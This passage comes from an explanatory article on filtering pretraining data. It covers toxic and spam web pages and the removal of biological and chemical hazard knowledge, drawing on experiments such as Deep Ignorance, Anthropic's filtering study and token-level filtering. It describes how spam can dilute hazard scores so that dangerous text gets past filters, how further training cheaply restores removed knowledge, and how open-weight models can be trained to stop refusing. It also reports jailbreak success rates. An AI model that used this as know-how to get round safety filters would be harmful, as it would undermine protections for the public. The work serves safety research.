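| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The model that had seen 4chan was more toxic than the clean model without correction, but less toxic with any of the corrections in the table. The fairest comparison is between the weakly steered 4chan model and the strongly steered clean model, because the 4chan model does better on both toxicity (16.3 against 19.8) and loss (2.65 against 2.88). Its toxicity score of 2.6 under strong steering is less impressive because, with a loss of 3.23, it had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. Beyond about 10% 4chan text, the benefit from steering shrank.

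The researchers also attacked the models with prompts designed to produce harmful answers. Under strong steering, the attack succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the 4chan model. The difference is 15 prompts out of 200, which could easily be chance.

These are small models. Also, 4chan posts are abusive arguments between people, so they give a model many examples of insults in context. A list of pornographic search phrases has no such context, so it may do less to teach a model the difference between acceptable and unacceptable text. The result also depends on somebody applying the correction, so a developer who releases a raw model would be releasing the more toxic version.

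#### The case for removal

Mendu and colleagues found toxic pages in Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, and argue for removing them before training. They collected 10,376 open-ended responses from leading models and judged 26.7% of them harmful. This shows that the models still needed better safeguards. It doesn't show that toxic web pages caused the harmful responses, because the test didn't compare models trained with and without those pages.

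A filter doesn't have to remove everything about sex or drugs. HarmFormer, a small classifier, was trained to separate toxic pages from those that discuss the same subjects neutrally. For toxic sexual content, it had a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.88, measured against labels from GPT-4o. Such a filter could avoid some of the losses that Longpre and colleagues found, because it would keep a clinical text about sexual health.

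HarmFormer would still have trouble with the example page because it has a fixed window, as FineWeb-Edu's classifier does. If the search phrases come last, its 1,024-token window covers fewer than 10 of the 30. If they come first, HarmFormer would probably label the page toxic, and a developer who dropped every page with that label would lose the medical text too.

On this evidence, removing explicit search spam seems better than keeping it. The experiments that favour keeping toxic text used either forum posts or filters that also removed good prose, and they give no reason to expect any benefit from training on lists of spam keywords.

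### Which of these findings concern mixed pages

None of these studies tested pages that combine spam with scholarly text. Alber and colleagues added false medical text, Xing and colleagues used separate tweets, and Li and colleagues used forum posts. Longpre and colleagues filtered real web pages, some of which may have been mixed, but they didn't examine the mixed pages on their own. The best evidence that spam affects what a model writes is still GPT-4o's trouble with the spam phrases in its vocabulary, and those phrases may not have come from mixed pages.

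The microscopy term is the closest example, because it began when unrelated words from the same scholarly page ran together. Spam inserted into a paper's sentences also puts unrelated words next to each other. If the spammer inserts phrases at random, each resulting combination will probably occur on only one page, and a model is unlikely to learn it. A spammer who copied the same mixed text onto thousands of pages would repeat each combination thousands of times, unless deduplication removed the copies.

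## Effects on dangerous scientific knowledge

The scholarly text on a mixed page is usually the part worth keeping, unless the copied paper describes something dangerous. Some developers remove text about biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear hazards before pretraining, so that the model never learns about them. This knowledge is hard to remove from a finished model, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing harmful requests.

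A developer who blocks a journal's web address removes the papers hosted there from the training data, but copies on document-sharing sites or spam pages may remain. The developer therefore has to recognise hazardous text by its content.

### A word list followed by a classifier

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested such a filter on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens, mostly from DCLM's web corpus, and added extra scientific and instructional text in a short final phase.

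The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Random guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a second version, the model isn't shown the options together, and its answer is the option it gives the highest probability.

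The filter has two stages:

1. A word list contains 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from 15,231 hazard-related papers. Pages with fewer than two of these terms stay in the corpus. About 8.4% of the web pages had two or more.
2. A small classifier scores the flagged pages, and the developer removes those above a threshold.

The researchers also tried removing every page that the word list flagged, without using the classifier. The table gives scores in per cent.

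| Filter | Hazard test, options shown | Hazard test, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Word list only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Word list, plus classifier in the final phase | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Word list and classifier throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden, but stayed roughly ten points above chance when the options were shown, possibly because the options still contained clues. The general scores hardly changed. Two averages were higher, but mostly because of one reading test, so they are weak evidence that filtering improves a model. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

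### Anthropic's experiment

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic that also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared several classifiers on synthetic documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written definition of harmful content, did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. Running it on a whole corpus would have cost too much, so they used a much smaller trained model that scored 0.94.

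Filtering lowered accuracy on the hazard questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model's advantage over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. The researchers found no significant drop in general knowledge, science, mathematics, code or prose at the threshold they chose. The effect looks smaller than in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, but the models, questions and thresholds were different.

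Good results on synthetic documents didn't guarantee a good filter. When the researchers added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second check on the small model's decisions, the resulting filter slightly raised the hazard score instead of lowering it. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents. A paper surrounded by search phrases would probably differ from them even more.

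### How spam changes a hazard score

A filter that averages over a whole page can miss a hazardous paper mixed with spam. One of Chen and colleagues' methods measures the density of hazard-related names in a document. Suppose the 700 copied words on the example page came from a hazardous paper and included 14 such names. The density would be 14/700 = 2% in the excerpt but 14/1,000 = 1.4% on the whole page. A filter with a 1.5% threshold would remove a clean copy of the excerpt but keep the spam page. Anthropic tried this method only alongside its trained classifier, where it didn't consistently help.

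O'Brien and colleagues' word list is less affected by surrounding spam, because two listed terms are enough to flag a page of any length. Their classifier is also partly protected, because it scores long pages in chunks. One chunk above the threshold is enough to remove the page, so spam in one chunk can't lower the score of another.

The classifier can process 8,192 tokens at once, so a 1,000-word page would probably fit into a single chunk. It would then score the paper and the spam together. The researchers set the threshold at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, so spam would have to lower a hazardous page's score a great deal for the page to pass the filter. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed only 0.94% of the web pages. A developer who raised the threshold to keep more biology text would also make it easier for spam to hide a hazardous passage.

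An adult word list would probably delete the page anyway, as it does some legitimate medical pages. Gambling phrases wouldn't trigger that list, but they would dilute a hazard score just as much. Deleting spam lines before scoring a page for hazards therefore seems sensible. On the example page, that would bring the density back to 2%.

### Twenty copies of one paper

Suppose 20 web pages each contain a copy of a hazardous paper, and a filter catches each copy with probability 0.95. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one copy survives is

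1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

On average, one copy survives (20 × 0.05).

In practice, a classifier's mistakes are correlated. It gives identical texts identical scores, so if the 20 pages are exactly the same, it catches either all of them or none. The chance that any copy survives is then only 5%, but if one does, all 20 do, so the average number of surviving copies is still one. Near-duplicate detection would merge most complete copies before they reached the filter, but it would usually miss a short excerpt on a spam page.

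Mixed pages make the mistakes less correlated, because each page surrounds the paper with different spam. Suppose 16 of the copies are identical and the other four are on spam pages. The filter catches the identical group with probability 0.95 and, because of dilution, each spam page with probability 0.80. If the five decisions are independent, the chance that something survives is

1 − 0.95 × 0.80^4 ≈ 0.61, or 61%.

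The 16 identical copies alone would give 5%, so nearly all of the added risk comes from four spam pages. These numbers are invented, and a real spam page might contain only a harmless part of the paper.

A model would probably learn little from a single copy that the filter missed, since Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed many exposures to store a fact reliably. But that copy adds to whatever the filter has left in textbooks, reviews and news articles. Larger models may also need fewer examples. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that remain after filtering.

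O'Brien and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Rathi and Radford did not measure how much hazardous knowledge a model learns from spam pages or mirrors, so their experiments can't show whether this is a serious risk. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists a broader question as unsolved, namely whether unsafe abilities can emerge in practice from data that a filter has approved. Researchers could test the narrower question safely by removing a harmless subject from a corpus, adding back a known number of spam-wrapped copies of the removed text, and measuring what the model learns.

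### Removing tokens instead of pages

A page-level filter keeps or drops a dangerous passage together with everything around it. Rathi and Radford instead removed individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge and tried to preserve biology, the most closely related subject. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu.

Part of their motivation was that a short passage can teach a model something even when the rest of the page is about another subject. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from brief French passages on English pages.

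Their method has three steps:

1. Label the medical tokens in a sample of text. For this they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can describe, such as references to health.
2. Train a small classifier on these labels. It uses the words on both sides of each token, so it can distinguish a computer virus from a biological one.
3. During pretraining, either leave the medical tokens in place but don't train the model to predict them, or replace them with a placeholder as well.

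Removal, the second option in step 3, had the larger effect. Rathi and Radford measured it by how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. For the largest model, this was less than 1/7,000 of the computation used to train the filtered model, compared with about 1/30 for page-level filtering. These ratios describe training efficiency, not how much medicine the model knew.

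Filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They also gave much worse answers to ordinary health questions, although the paper inconsistently reports the drop in correctness as a factor of 10 in one place and up to 20 in another. In a separate comparison of 521-million-parameter models, token filtering reduced knowledge of biology less than page filtering did for the same loss of medical knowledge.

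A developer who uses a token filter still needs a spam filter. If the example page contained dangerous passages, a perfect token filter would remove them but leave all 300 words of adult phrases.

#### The cost of labelling errors

Even the best token classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens. To test how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of its labels at random and trained new models. A small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective, and each further increase had a smaller effect.

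Developers can partly compensate by removing more text. When the researchers lowered the classifier's threshold, they caught more of the medical text but also removed more of everything else. Stricter filtering hurt larger models less, because they could learn the other subjects from what remained, but it still made them worse overall.

Random errors may poorly represent the errors a classifier makes on mixed pages. Flipping labels at random lets through scattered words, whereas a classifier confused by spam might let through a whole paragraph. A language model would probably learn more from that paragraph than from the same number of scattered words.

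### The cost to biology and medicine

The main objection to broad filtering is that it removes useful science along with the hazards. O'Brien and colleagues' word list caught 98% of the hazard-related documents in their test sets, but only 44 to 58% of the documents it flagged were hazard-related. It flagged about 35 million of the 410 million web pages in their corpus.

Adding the classifier didn't prevent all such mistakes. The documents removed from the final training phase included a review of the causes of Crohn's disease, a study of hepatitis B patients, a news report on oil prices during the Covid pandemic and an article about a cancelled basketball tournament. The researchers acknowledge that they deliberately removed too much rather than too little.

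Supporters of filtering can reply that the measured losses are small. MMLU scores fell by 1.7 points with the word list alone and by 0.1 points when the classifier checked the final phase. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss on chemistry and biology questions. But MMLU averages results across 57 subjects, so a large loss in one or two of them could barely change the overall score.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) repeated the medicine experiment with models of up to 1.03 billion parameters and measured the neighbouring subject separately. For page filtering, the researchers removed the most medical pages, which made up 20% of the corpus's tokens. They also tested suppression, which adds a training step at regular intervals to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed pages. The table shows how much each method raised the largest model's loss on the correct answers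 to test questions, so a higher number means more damage.

| Method | Medicine | Biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |
| Page filtering with suppression | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 |

Both kinds of filtering damaged a model's knowledge of biology about a third as much as its knowledge of medicine, and did very little damage to its general knowledge. The objection therefore holds for neighbouring subjects but not for a model's knowledge as a whole. A filter aimed at a narrow set of hazards should do less damage than one that removes medicine in general, provided it can distinguish hazardous material from ordinary medicine.

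It's easier to separate hazards from useful material when the data has reliable labels. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. A public database records which organism each protein comes from. In the largest model (3 billion parameters), filtering clearly worsened predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins but left predictions for other proteins almost unchanged. Most of the damage was to predictions for retroviruses, while predictions for some other viral families hardly worsened. Web text has no such labels, and a mixed page would be especially hard to assign to one category.

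Another option is to keep the knowledge and control access to it. Token Inoculation, the method in *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), trains a model to refuse hazardous questions unless they come after a special marker. On a hosted model, only the company running it can add the marker. This avoids the loss of useful science, but it works less well for open-weight models, because anyone who runs one can add the marker.

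### What filtering did not prevent

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 test questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well, so a search tool could make up for much of what they hadn't learned. A safeguard added after pretraining reduced this problem, but all the defences failed when the researchers both supplied passages and trained the models further on hazard-related text.

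Further training alone can also restore the missing knowledge. However, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens of hazard-related text, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues still estimate that the computation for such an attack would cost less than $100. For their own largest protein model, recovering the lost performance cost $47 to $79 in computing time. Both figures assume that the attacker already has suitable data, which may be harder to get than the computing time. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the data and questions for WMDP, the benchmark family that includes their hazard test, cost over $200,000 to produce.

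Glarou and Jaggi's largest page-filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly a dozen papers of 6,000 words, to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. With suppression, it needed about 2.1 million. Predicting medical text is easier than answering medical questions, since much of it depends on vocabulary and style. A dozen papers at the end of training also have far more influence than the same papers scattered among millions of other pages, so a dozen copies that survive a filter would not necessarily undo it.

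Filtering also seems to limit harmful abilities more effectively in broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts to help with dangerous science, and that only a small part of the corpus contains them. A model can be rude or toxic without such facts, so removing a set of documents is less likely to prevent that behaviour.

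### What developers disclose

Developers publish little about their hazard filters. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues noted that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, by what method, or how they checked the result. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, published in August 2026, found that model cards still often omit the amount of data filtered.

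Reflection's November 2026 report on Beam is more specific about what Reflection removed: duplicates, adult material and sensitive personal data. The report defers filters for individual harms to future models. Beam answered 52% of the text-only questions on a test of practical virology, compared with 21.1% for human experts. Reflection nevertheless rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning the model adds no material risk beyond that of comparable open-weight models.

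Developers of specialised biology models have described more clearly what they exclude. Maiwald and colleagues report that the training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Outsiders can compare these exclusions with public databases, which they can't do when a developer says only that it filtered harmful text.
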